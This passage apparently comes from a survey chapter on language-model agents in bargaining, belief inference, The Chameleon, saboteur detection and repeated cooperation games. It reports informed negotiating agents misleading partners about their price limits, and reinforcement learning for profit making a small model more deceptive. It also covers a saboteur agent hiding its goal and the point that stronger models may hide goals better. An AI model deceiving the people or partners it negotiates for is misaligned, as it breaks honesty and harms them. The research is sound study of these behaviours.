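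In each of up to six rounds, the agents sent free-form messages and named prices simultaneously. As in Chatterjee and Samuelson's procedure, they traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. If six rounds passed without a deal, both got nothing. Unlike in the earlier bicycle example, the researchers always drew the seller's limit from the lower half of a price band and the buyer's from the upper half (for rice, $1.20 to $2.10 and $2.10 to $3.00). A deal was therefore always worth making, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem didn't apply.

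In the four information conditions, both agents knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other side's limit still knew the range it came from. Five models took part, each playing against a copy of itself: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba. Each model played 80 trials per condition, for 1,600 in all.

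The agents reached a deal in 97.5 to 100 per cent of trials for every model and condition. The table shows the seller's average advantage, so a negative number means the buyer got the larger share.

| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both | Each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.04 | −0.41 | +0.36 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.13 | −0.41 | +0.29 | −0.06 |
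| GPT-5.2 | −0.08 | −0.33 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | −0.19 | +0.33 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.30 | +0.19 |

With every language model, the less-informed side took most of the surplus, whether it was the buyer or the seller. Standard bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will take most of it. When only the seller knew both limits, a Sonnet 4.6 buyer took about 70 per cent of the surplus, which in the rice example means a price of about $1.29. When only the buyer knew both limits, sellers took between 62 and 68 per cent.

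The theoretical prediction comes from related procedures, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues use it only as a rough guide. Their own procedure allows almost any split. If both agents know both limits and both name $1.20 in the last round, neither can do better by naming another price, and the same is true of every price between $1 and $2. An uneven split is therefore not surprising in itself, but it is surprising that the split consistently favoured the side that knew less.

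### Why ignorance paid

The offers show how this happened. Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured every offer relative to the surplus and averaged across the five models. Converted to the rice example, their averages look like this:

| | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's opening bid | $1.12 | $0.71 |
| Seller's opening price | $1.88 | $1.82 |
| Buyer's last bid | $1.48 | $1.36 |
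| Seller's last price | $1.45 | $1.32 |

A buyer that knows the seller's limit has little reason to bid below it, but one that knows only a range for that limit tends to open near the low end, typically about a fifth of the way up. About two thirds of uninformed buyers opened below the seller's true limit, and 71 per cent of uninformed sellers opened above the buyer's. With full information, only 5 to 7 per cent of opening offers were that extreme. Uninformed agents then conceded more than fully informed ones, but they had started so far from the other side's limit that they still got better deals. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to Thomas Schelling's 1960 observation that weakness is often strength in bargaining. An agent that doesn't know it is asking for too much can look just like one that has committed to a tough position.

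The informed agents also gave in too easily. Their opening offers were slightly less demanding than when both sides were informed, and they conceded more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that an informed agent, knowing a good deal exists, settles for it instead of pressing for a better price.

The last column of the first table indicates that the informed agents used a true belief badly, rather than replying sensibly to a stubborn partner. The prompts, as the researchers describe them, at most told an agent the other side's limit, not what the other side knew. A buyer that knew only its own limit was therefore in the same position whether or not the seller knew both, so an informed seller could have bargained exactly as an uninformed one did. As in the folder game, an agent with a secret can always act as though it had none, and here that would have earned it more. Sonnet 4.6 sellers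 got 47 per cent of the surplus when they didn't know the buyer's limit and 29 per cent when they did. The gap runs the same way for all five models and for buyers as well as sellers.

The informed agents got poor prices even though their messages were misleading. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, scored how truthful each informed agent was about its own limit, on a scale where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, 2 is withholding information without lying, and 4 is helping the other side even at one's own expense. When only one side was informed, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model. In one exchange, a Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed agents mildly believed their partners but still did better than them. Their credulity averaged 2.25 to 2.69 on a similar scale, where 2 means weighing claims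 critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

At least for GPT-5.2, most of the uninformed players' advantage came from the numbers rather than the messages. Removing the messages halved the advantage for uninformed buyers and left it roughly unchanged for uninformed sellers.

The judge's scores warrant more caution than the prices. When a second model, GLM 5.2, scored the same trials, it also rated informed agents well short of honest, but it rated uninformed buyers as slightly sceptical for three of the five models. In a check of 20 trials, one author's scores exactly matched GPT-5.2's only 27 per cent of the time and were usually harsher. The price reversal doesn't depend on any judge, but it comes entirely from models playing copies of themselves, so it may partly reflect how two agents with the same habits interact.

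### Training a small model for profit

Training can make an agent bargain harder. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. The reward was the agent's own share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. It neither favoured nor penalised deception.

They first trained the model as a buyer that knew both limits, facing an untrained seller. The average price moved in its favour by 0.45 of the surplus, or 45 cents in the rice example, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35 from a starting point near 2. Training it as an informed seller raised the price by 0.35 or 0.47 of the surplus, depending on the training algorithm, and lowered its honesty score by 0.44 or 0.72. With the algorithm that raised the price more, the average price ended up slightly above the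 buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. That seller also closed deals 28 percentage points less often than before training.

The buyer may have learned to use its information. Its training moved the price more than twice as far when it knew the seller's limit as when neither side knew the other's, although it had also trained with that knowledge. The seller seems to have learned simply to ask for more. Its training raised the price more when neither side knew the other's limit than in the situation it had trained in, and only slightly less when the buyer alone knew both limits.

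When a model was trained in both roles against itself, prices tilted towards the seller, the two sides closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 0.14 of the surplus. The loss of honesty appeared with groceries and at every other price level the researchers tried, up to goods worth $10,000.

### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

In the haggling experiment, the researchers gave the informed agents their beliefs. Agents usually have to form beliefs from a partner's actions, and asking a model what it believes may not reveal what it has inferred. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) instead examined the internals of three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

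As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Sobotka and colleagues recorded these just before the model chose its move. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that predicts a hidden fact about the game, such as how often the opponent plays A. They fitted the weights on one set of games and tested the probe on others. If the probe predicts the fact well, the information is present in the model in a simple form, and the researchers call it an internal belief. For comparison, they also asked the model to state the fact in words.

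The games were repeated two-move games against an opponent with a fixed random strategy, a three-player version of Kuhn poker, and a word game called The Chameleon. The researchers probed for the agents' internal beliefs about five hidden facts, and for four of them the internal belief was more accurate than the stated one. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, which required a cruder probe. An evaluator who relies on what an agent reports about its partner may therefore underestimate what the agent has inferred.

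A probe might also infer the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To check, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on the raw facts in the prompt, without the model. This predictor did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, a task that takes little more than counting past moves. It was close to chance at finding the game's Nash equilibrium and at telling which of two types the opponent was, so the model must have done part of the inference in those two cases.

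Identifying an opponent's type is the task closest to Harsanyi's theory, and the models got worse at it as the inference grew longer. In the easiest version, the prompt described two possible opponents, for example one that plays A 28 per cent of the time and one that plays it 63 per cent of the time. The two larger models' internal beliefs matched the correct opponent in more than 75 per cent of games, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, each type played differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, and accuracy fell below 65 per cent. In the hardest version, the types differed only in their payoffs, so the model had to work out how a player with each set of payoffs would behave and compare that with the moves it had seen. Inferring a goal from behaviour requires this kind of reasoning, and accuracy on this version was sometimes close to chance.

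Even so, Llama chose a best reply in 94 per cent of the games where types differed only in their payoffs, more often than in the easiest version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it reacted directly to the opponent's past moves without identifying a type. That would be enough for the learning theorems, which require only predictions of moves. But the 94 per cent may overstate the model's skill. In many zero-sum games, such as matching pennies, all of a player's moves have the same expected payoff against an opponent that follows its equilibrium strategy, so few moves may have counted as mistakes.

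### Beliefs that stop keeping up

An agent also has to keep revising its beliefs during the interaction. In the easiest version above, each time the opponent plays A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. Each B roughly halves them. Sobotka and colleagues compared these updates with how the models' beliefs changed. In the early rounds, internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule fairly closely, and more closely than stated beliefs did. The correlation then fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the two-move games and by the third turn in the other two games.

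The later revisions still went in the right direction, but they were too small. In the earlier example of a partner that honours either 90 or 50 per cent of deals, ten honoured deals in a row made a Bayesian agent 99.7 per cent sure of the better type. An agent that reacted at half strength throughout would be 95 per cent sure. The difference is small in this case, but reacting at half strength would also delay the agent's response when a good partner turned bad.

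The models also retained some rounds better than others. In Llama's activations after 15 rounds, the probe learned to recover the opponent's first and latest moves most quickly and the middle ones most slowly. Sobotka and colleagues point out that a partner could exploit this by cheating in the middle and behaving well at the start and end. They didn't test this attack, and an agent whose harness keeps a running tally of good and bad shipments should be less vulnerable to it.

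### From belief to move

Even accurate beliefs had limited influence on what the models did. For the two-move games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best reply to the model's internal belief about its opponent's strategy. This reply had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. Llama's own play closed only about a third of the gap between random and perfect play, while the best reply to its internal belief would have closed nearly all of it. The pattern was the same when the researchers used the models' stated beliefs.

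Part of the problem was a bias towards the label A. The model often chose the best reply with more than 90 per cent probability when it was labelled A, but with much lower probability when it was labelled B, even if the model's internal belief clearly favoured B. The model still preferred A when the researchers swapped the order in which the prompt listed the moves.

The researchers also tried to change the beliefs directly, by adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model was running. If a model acts on the changed belief, its moves should shift towards those it would make if that belief were true. The moves shifted this way in about 70 per cent of trials in the two-move games, where chance would give 50, and in about half of trials for gpt-oss in poker. Writing the internal belief into the prompt affected behaviour much more and reduced the preference for A, but it didn't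 reliably raise payoffs.

The probe may have found only a by-product of the model's reasoning, while something else in the activations drives its choices. That would explain why changing the belief had a weak effect. It wouldn't explain the lost payoffs, because the model had the information and the payoff table and needed only to compare two expected values.

The test was severe, however, because the models had to answer with only a single letter and couldn't work through the comparison in writing. With GPT-5.4 mini, a newer commercial model, the gap between belief and action largely disappeared in games with two moves but returned in games with three.

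### Telling strangers too much

An agent that isn't sure whom it is dealing with has to decide how much to reveal while it finds out. Players face this choice in the game The Chameleon. Three of the four players know which of 16 words is the secret one. The fourth, the chameleon, doesn't, and the others don't know who it is. Each player in turn says one word related to the secret word, and then all four vote on who the chameleon is. If the chameleon is caught, it gets one guess at the secret word. The other three win only if they catch it and it guesses wrong.

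In the game Chameleon, players must give clues specific enough to show that they aren't the chameleon, the player who doesn't know the secret, but not so obvious that they give the secret away. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2026) had GPT-5 play the chameleon against trios of six different models, for a hundred games each.

| Model playing the other three | Caught the chameleon | Chameleon then guessed the word | Trio won |
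|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 98% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 83% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 91% | 2% |

Five of the six models caught the chameleon more often than the 25 per cent expected from blind guessing. GPT-5 caught it most often but still lost every game, presumably because the clues that let its players recognise one another also revealed the word to the chameleon.

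A strategy that requires no skill would have done better. If everybody says the same word whatever the secret is, the chameleon blends in perfectly and the other three catch it one time in four. The chameleon also learns nothing about the secret, so its guess is wrong 15 times out of 16, and the other three win 1/4 × 15/16, or about 23 per cent of games. Karabag and colleagues prove that clues which hide the secret completely can't do much better, and that clues which reveal it clearly do far worse as the number of players grows. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the 23 per cent assumes that the players have agreed on their word in advance.

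The bargaining agents, by contrast, guarded their price limits closely and often misled each other about them. Perhaps this is because a price limit is obviously something to hide, whereas players in The Chameleon reveal the secret through clues they mean to be helpful. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake by explaining to a new supplier why it needs the parts by Friday.

### Spotting a saboteur and still missing the deal

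The Chameleon's players never meet their opponent again, but in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could form opinions of each other over 20 negotiations. In each negotiation, five parties had to agree on a package, made up of one of four options for each of five issues. Each party had its own private scores for the options and a minimum total score that it should accept. A package passed if at least four of the five parties accepted it, and they had 15 rounds to find one. One party was secretly a saboteur that wanted every negotiation to fail and had a plausible cover story. Every negotiation had at least seven packages that all four honest parties could accept, so they never needed the saboteur's vote.

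After each negotiation, every agent gave each of the others a trust score from 0 to 1, and it carried only these scores into the next negotiation. The researchers tried three ways of producing them. In the first, the model counted instances of good and bad faith, and code turned the counts into a score. The score was (*g* + 1)/(*g* + *b* + 2), a simple form of Bayesian updating, where *g* and *b* are the accumulated good and bad evidence, with older evidence counting for less. In the second, the model filled in a fixed checklist of behaviour, such as casting the deciding vote against a package. In the third, the model chose its own criteria.

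Most of the analysis covers two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the main setting, which had four honest parties, two tough and two accommodating, agents trusted the saboteur least in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments by the fifth negotiation. No scoring method was best for both models, but the Bayesian one was the most dependable.

Trust scores alone did not significantly raise the number of agreements for either model, but an instruction explaining how to use them in proposals and votes helped Grok. The clearest results come from a second setting with one tough and three accommodating honest parties. Without trust scores, Grok's agents reached agreement in this setting 45.5 per cent of the time.

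| How Grok's agents scored trust | Scores, no instruction | The same scores, with the instruction | Instruction throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts turned into a score by code | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Checklist | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

For the middle column, Sarker and colleagues saved the scores that agents had formed without the instruction and gave them to agents that had it. Agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, although the information about each partner was the same. Agreement didn't rise significantly when they gave the instruction with random or identical scores, so the agents needed both accurate scores and advice on using them. In the main setting, which had more tough bargainers, adding the instruction to the same scores raised agreement by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could have been due to chance.

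A package could pass with one rejection but not two. The saboteur could be counted on to reject, so one more rejection was enough to block a deal. In about 90 per cent of the main-setting negotiations that failed when Gemini's agents had trust scores, a package acceptable to all honest parties had come up, and a single tough bargainer had voted it down alongside the saboteur. With Grok, the share was up to 48 per cent. Judging by its private reasoning, the tough bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it noticed in fewer than 1 per cent of cases that this made its own vote decisive. Some agents concluded instead that their vote did not matter because the package would fail anyway.

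The tough bargainers' instructions encouraged some of this stubbornness. They were to reject by default any package that only just beat their minimum, and to settle only once convinced that the others had nothing more to give. But the agents in the middle column had the same instructions and settled more often, and the honest parties' total gains generally rose with the number of agreements, so holding out had been losing them money.

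An agent's own role also affected how it interpreted the evidence. When Grok's agents chose their own criteria and had the instruction, tough bargainers gave the saboteur an average trust score of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from accommodating agents. Tough bargainers often took its constant rejections as a sign of reliability, while accommodating agents took them as unwillingness to cooperate.

Gemini's trust scores were more accurate when it chose its own criteria, but it gained less from them. When a tough-bargaining Gemini agent blocked a workable package with its vote, it had usually ignored its trust scores or set them aside.

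### What is left of the Bayesian picture

In Harsanyi's approach, an agent estimates how likely each type of partner is and then makes the best reply. The agents in these experiments inferred their partners' types better than a sceptic might expect when the inference was short and the record was recent. They were less reliable at choosing the best reply. They conceded too much when they knew the other side's limit, chose options by their letter labels instead of their payoffs, and voted with a saboteur they had already recognised.

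This is a serious problem for using the theory to predict agents' behavior. Kang's convergence theorem, for instance, requires agents' replies to become nearly optimal. A preference for the letter A could prevent that because, unlike the randomness of posterior sampling, it need not fade as an agent becomes sure of its partner.

It is also unclear what an agent's "type" should include. For an ideally rational player, the belief it holds, the belief it reports and the belief implied by its moves are the same, but Sobotka and colleagues found that all three differed for a single model. To predict A's next move, B's agent should probably use the belief implied by A's past moves, which it would have to estimate by observing A's behaviour, as those who prefer measurement recommend.

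In Sobotka and colleagues' two-move games, the best reply to the model's own belief was nearly as good as perfect play. Designers could have ordinary code calculate that reply, as it did for Kang's most successful agents, though this is harder when the moves are sentences. A company can also decide what to tell its agent, and the haggling results suggest that more information is not always better.

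### Weak models or a lasting problem?

Some of these failures probably belong to particular models and prompts. Stronger models have since overtaken all of those tested. GPT-5.4 Mini was better than the open models at acting on its beliefs, at least when it had only two moves to choose from. In the saboteur study, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini reached agreement in about 95 per cent of negotiations without any trust scores, so the scores had little left to improve, although nearly 15 per cent of GPT-5.4 Mini's agreements involved an agent accepting less than its minimum. In the second setting, a paragraph of instructions largely fixed Grok's failure, so that failure was not a deep one.

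Limited capability is a less plausible explanation for the haggling result. All five models showed it, and two of the most capable, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, showed it most strongly when only the seller was informed. The small Qwen3-8B, before its training, did not show it at all. Informed agents may give way because developers have trained them to be agreeable, though this is a guess. If so, a more capable model could concede just as much. Training for profit made agents bargain harder, but in these runs it also made them more deceptive.

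However capable models become, an agent can learn about its partner's goals only from what the partner's behaviour reveals. The opponents in the two-move games followed fixed strategies and had no reason to hide them. The saboteur had a reason to hide its goal, but it could achieve that goal only by blocking agreements, so it gave new evidence in every negotiation. A supplier that honours small orders while waiting to cheat on a large one gives no such evidence. Better models may also be better at hiding their goals. When Sarker and colleagues had Gemini and Grok agents face each other's saboteurs, the agents identified Gemini's in 97 to 99 per cent of assessments and Grok's in 89 to 96 per cent.

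## Does an unknown end help or harm cooperation?

A supplier that honours small orders while waiting to cheat on a large one needs the relationship to last until the large order arrives. After that, its only reason to deal honestly is the business it could still lose. In both cases, its choice depends on how long the two agents expect to deal with each other. Game theory makes opposite predictions about cooperation when both sides know the end and when it comes at random. Many language-model agents face neither situation, because an operator can close a session without notice and without stating any odds.

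### Two results from one payoff table

Backward induction rules out cooperation when both agents in the monthly parts swap know that the twelfth swap is the last. Both will shade in the twelfth whatever happened before, so honouring the eleventh doesn't lead to better treatment in the twelfth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier swap. Each company earns 12 over the year instead of 36. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves the same result for a donation game, in which the donor gives up some payoff to help and gets nothing directly in return.

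For the argument to work, each agent must know the end date and also what the other agent knows about it. When A's agent decides on the eleventh swap, it can disregard the twelfth only if it knows that B's agent also expects the twelfth to be the last. To disregard the eleventh when deciding on the tenth, it must also know that B's agent knows that A's agent expects this. Each earlier swap adds another level of knowledge about the other agent's knowledge, so cooperation in a long relationship unravels only if the agents have something close to common knowledge of when it ends.

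Now suppose that another swap follows each one with probability δ, and that both agents know δ. Each plans to honour until the other shades and then to shade permanently, a strategy called grim trigger. An agent that always honours expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). One that shades now gets 5, followed by 1 in every later swap, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honouring is at least as good if

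3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Shading gains an agent 2 points now but loses it 2 in every later swap, so it has no net benefit if the agent expects at least one more swap on average. At a continuation probability of one half, the agent expects exactly one more, so cooperation can survive in relationships that last only two swaps on average.

Tit-for-tat is a softer threat, so it needs a higher δ to deter shading. An agent can shade once, then restore cooperation by honouring the next swap while its partner shades. This gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next swap, so δ must be at least 2/3 to deter it. Permanent shading by both sides remains an equilibrium at every value of δ, so a long expected future makes honest trade possible but does not guarantee it.

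### A little doubt about a known end

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that slight doubt about the other player's type can sustain cooperation even when both sides know the last round. Suppose *T* swaps remain and A's agent sees a 1 per cent chance that B's agent will follow grim trigger to the end, perhaps because its developer trained it that way. If A shades now, it gets at most 5 and both shade from then on, so its total is at most *T* + 4. If A honours until B first shades, it earns 3*T* against a grim-trigger agent. An opportunist can cheat it at most once, so against that type it earns at least *T* − 1. Its expected total is then at least 0.01 × 3*T* + 0.99 × (*T* − 1), which is more than *T* + 4 once *T* reaches 250.

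An opportunistic B can work this out too. While more than 250 swaps remain, A will honour swaps as long as B does, so B does best by acting like the committed type. Shading can begin only in a final stretch, and how long that stretch is depends on the size of the doubt, not the length of the relationship. The 250 is a crude upper limit. With a 10 per cent doubt, the same calculation gives 25.

Doubt about when the game ends can have a similar effect. Abraham Neyman's *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) shows that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the length can sustain cooperation. The players always know the length to within a fixed margin, and with probability 1 − ε they know it exactly. They also know that they know it, and so on for εT levels, where T is the number of rounds. With 1,000 rounds and an ε of 1 per cent, that is ten levels, while reasoning back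 from the last round to the first would take about a thousand. The missing levels therefore block the reasoning that would undermine cooperation, whereas in Rubinstein's email game a missing level prevented a profitable joint order.

### Who knows what about the end

The one-half threshold applies only when both agents know the stopping odds. If nobody states a length or a probability, each agent must rely on its own beliefs. Suppose A's agent thinks the continuation probability is equally likely to be 99 or 20 per cent. It expects 99 more swaps in the first case and a quarter of a swap in the second, or about 50 on average, so it should honour if B's agent will do the same. Each swap that takes place also multiplies the odds that the true figure is 99 per cent by almost five. But if B's agent is sure that the figure is 20 per cent, it will shade at once, and if A's agent suspects this, it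 should shade too.

Prompts can also give vague odds that a game will continue. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), every game lasts thirty rounds, but the model is told only that there is a good chance of another round.

A known maximum can undo the benefit of uncertainty. If both agents know that their operator never allows more than fifteen swaps, they will shade in the fifteenth if they reach it. They will therefore shade in the fourteenth, and so on back to the first, even if the session is likely to close much sooner.

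The outcome changes again when only one side knows when the swaps will end. Suppose B's company will close its account after the twelfth swap and only B's agent knows this. A's agent thinks each swap has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. B gets 3 + 5 = 8 by honouring the eleventh swap and shading in the twelfth, but only 5 + 1 = 6 by shading in both. Waiting is also better in every earlier month, so B honours the first eleven swaps and shades in the last.

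| Who knows that the twelfth swap is the last | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both, as common knowledge | 12 | 12 |
| Only B | 33 | 38 |
| Neither, and both honour throughout | 36 | 36 |

When only B knows the end date, A earns 3 points less than if neither knew it, but 21 more than if both did. A's agent should keep honouring even if it expects B to betray it at the end, because at any point honouring is worth 27 points to it on average and shading first is worth 13.6. The risk of a final betrayal does raise the minimum continuation probability at which honouring is A's better choice, from 0.5 to about 0.64.

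B's advantage disappears if A's agent secretly finds out the date. A would then shade in the eleventh swap, one month before B planned to, and finish with 36 points to B's 31. If B suspected this, it would have to shade in the tenth, and backward induction would begin again.

*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) studies how far such suspicions can go before cooperation fails. Each of two partners knows when it will leave, but not when the other will. If the two dates are independent, both can cooperate until one reaches its last period, under exactly the same odds as if neither knew any date. Cooperation becomes harder when a single event, such as the closure of a marketplace, may remove both at once, because a partner that sees its own end coming then suspects that the other does too.

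In Salmi's model, a player who works loses *P* and its partner gains *R*. If *P* is 1 and *R* is 3, a simple trigger strategy no longer sustains cooperation once the chance of a shared end reaches one half. More complicated strategies, in which the partners begin to randomize as their own exits approach, can still sustain it for most of a long relationship, unless the shared end is certain. Salmi suggests that organisations facing changes may do better to tell people privately than publicly.

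### Stated odds of stopping

Not all models respond to the chance of stopping as the threshold predicts. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments that used the same payoffs as the parts swap and told the models the chance that a match would stop after each round. Two copies of each model competed with two copies of each of ten standard strategies, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. The table covers Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, both long superseded. The middle columns are calculated as if matches had no round limit, although the researchers stopped every match at 30 rounds.

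| Chance of stopping | Expected later rounds | Points lost to permanent retaliation | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 18 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 3 | 6 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Defecting against a cooperative partner gains 2 points, so retaliation is enough to deter it at the two lower stopping chances but much too weak at the highest. Gemini's cooperation collapsed where retaliation was too weak to deter defection, as predicted. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least to gain from it, and it had died out by the third phase. In one explanation of a move, it mentioned the 75 per cent chance of stopping and then cooperated to build trust.

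The results don't show where between 25 and 75 per cent Gemini would have changed its behaviour. Each of these tournaments ran only once, and the mix of opponents changed as it went on, which affects the cooperation rates.

The threshold also assumes that retaliation is permanent, but some models return to cooperating after a partner defects. In a separate tournament, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63 per cent of the time after a partner had exploited it and 40 per cent of the time after both had defected. Against a partner with those rates, an agent that defected in every round would average about 3.06 points, slightly more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating would then not be the better choice at any continuation probability. This is a rough estimate, because the rates combine Haiku's responses to several kinds of opponent.

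A stated chance of continuing can also change behaviour when it has no effect on the game. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) adapted an experiment that Pedro Dal Bó had run with people. Some sessions had a stated continuation probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Others had a known length of one, two or four rounds, equal to the expected lengths under those probabilities. The table shows average cooperation for six older models and for the people in the original experiment.

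| Expected rounds | Models, random end | Models, known end | People, random end | People, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 16% | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 38% | 21% | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 38% | 24% | 38% | 21% |

When the continuation probability is zero, the game always ends after one round, so the two versions in the top row are the same game. People treated them almost identically, but the models cooperated twice as often when the rules mentioned continuation. With these payoffs, the grim-trigger threshold is about 0.54, so theory predicts more cooperation at a continuation probability of 0.75 than at 0.5. People did cooperate more at 0.75, but the models did not.

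Two Claude models account for most of the gap between the models' columns. Claude 3.5 cooperated in at least 98 per cent of choices whenever the end was random, even when the continuation probability was zero. The other four models cooperated in an average of 14 per cent of choices with a continuation probability of 0.75 and 18 per cent with a known length of four. These longest games show no sign that a random end helped those four models cooperate.

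### A known last round that models often survive

Backward induction predicts no cooperation in a dilemma with a known end, but some newer models cooperate for most of the game. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told models how many rounds they would play, usually ten. Across the ten-round cooperation games, which included several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds. Its cooperation rate stayed above 54 per cent through the ninth round, then dropped to zero in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100 per cent and still cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time in every round.

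Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 played against programmed strategies, not other models, and only once in each combination of game and opponent. Against tit-for-tat with the parts-swap payoffs, honouring for nine rounds and shading in the tenth earns 32 points, compared with 30 for always honouring and 14 for always shading. Tit-for-tat doesn't react to the end date, so it behaves like the partner in the earlier example who doesn't know the end, and the informed side should follow Gemini's pattern.

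Claude's last-round cooperation is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that the model may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but can't rule out that it isn't inclined to apply backward induction. Either way, if even a minority of agents will honour a final deal when breaking it would benefit them more, the doubt that Kreps and colleagues' argument relies on is reasonable.

These newer models also forgave less than Claude 3 Haiku. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5 per cent of the time after an opponent defected. If that rate held in the parts swap, a partner that always shaded would earn about 1.18 a round after its first betrayal, and the threshold would be about 0.52, close to the textbook value.

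Cooperation also lasted when models were told nothing about the end of the game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had seven models play fifteen rounds of a dilemma with the parts-swap payoffs. The models saw the round number but were not told how long the game would last. They cooperated 94.5 per cent of the time in the first two rounds and 89.5 per cent in the last five. They could also exchange messages, so the unstated length may not fully explain the cooperation.

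In the uncorrected records, cooperation falls to 76 per cent, mostly because of a software fault. When Kimi K2 used up its text allowance and returned an empty answer, the harness recorded a defection. This happened in 1,498 of its 1,920 moves. The fall could be mistaken for a response to the game's approaching end, and a trading partner that saw only the recorded moves couldn't have told the fault from deliberate defection.

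### When one attack ends the game

Knowing when the game would end reduced cooperation far more in a game that allowed no retaliation. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), agents chose between attacking and doing nothing in each period. The outcomes ranked in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, but a single attack ended the game. The software stopped any game still running after ten periods. In most conditions, the prompt described the number of periods as unknown, but in one it specified exactly ten.

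Each of four models played 20 games in each of four conditions, for 320 games in all. The table shows the share of games that ended in war. The rates for each model are calculated from Chupilkin's overall figures and the changes reported for that model.

| Model | Unstated length | Known length of ten | Unstated length, with messages | Unstated length, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
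| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 100% | 30% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| All four | 65% | 100% | 42.5% | 81.3% |

The comparison between known and unstated lengths uses 160 of these games. It is unusually well controlled because the true limit was the same and only the agents' information differed. Claude Sonnet shows the effect most clearly, since it never attacked when the length was unstated but always ended up at war when the length was known. Messages also reduced war, although they revealed nothing about when the game would end.

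All 80 games with a known length ended in war, 60 in the first period and 20 later. With an unstated length, 51 of 80 ended in war in the first period, one in the second, and 28 stayed peaceful. Wars came later on average when the length was known, after 1.7 peaceful periods compared with 0.02, but not because knowing the end delayed wars that would have happened anyway. These averages exclude games that stayed peaceful, and knowing the end seems to have caused wars in games that would otherwise have done so, some in the first period and the rest later.

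An agent in the parts swap can risk one bad shipment to learn how its partner behaves, then retaliate if necessary. In Chupilkin's game, an agent that held back and was attacked got the worst outcome and had no second chance. GPT-5 called attacking in the first period the "maximin, risk-dominant choice", which is the worst-case reasoning discussed earlier. The lack of a second chance probably explains much of the contrast with Affonso's results, where many models kept cooperating despite a known end, although the games and prompts also differed in other ways.

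### Reasoning backward or recalling the answer

Chupilkin's agents often used backward induction to explain their attacks when they knew the length. This was the main argument in 27.3 per cent of their private reasoning entries, compared with 1.2 per cent when the length was unstated. Gemini reasoned backward from the tenth period to the first and concluded that attacking immediately was the only strategy consistent with rational play at every point.

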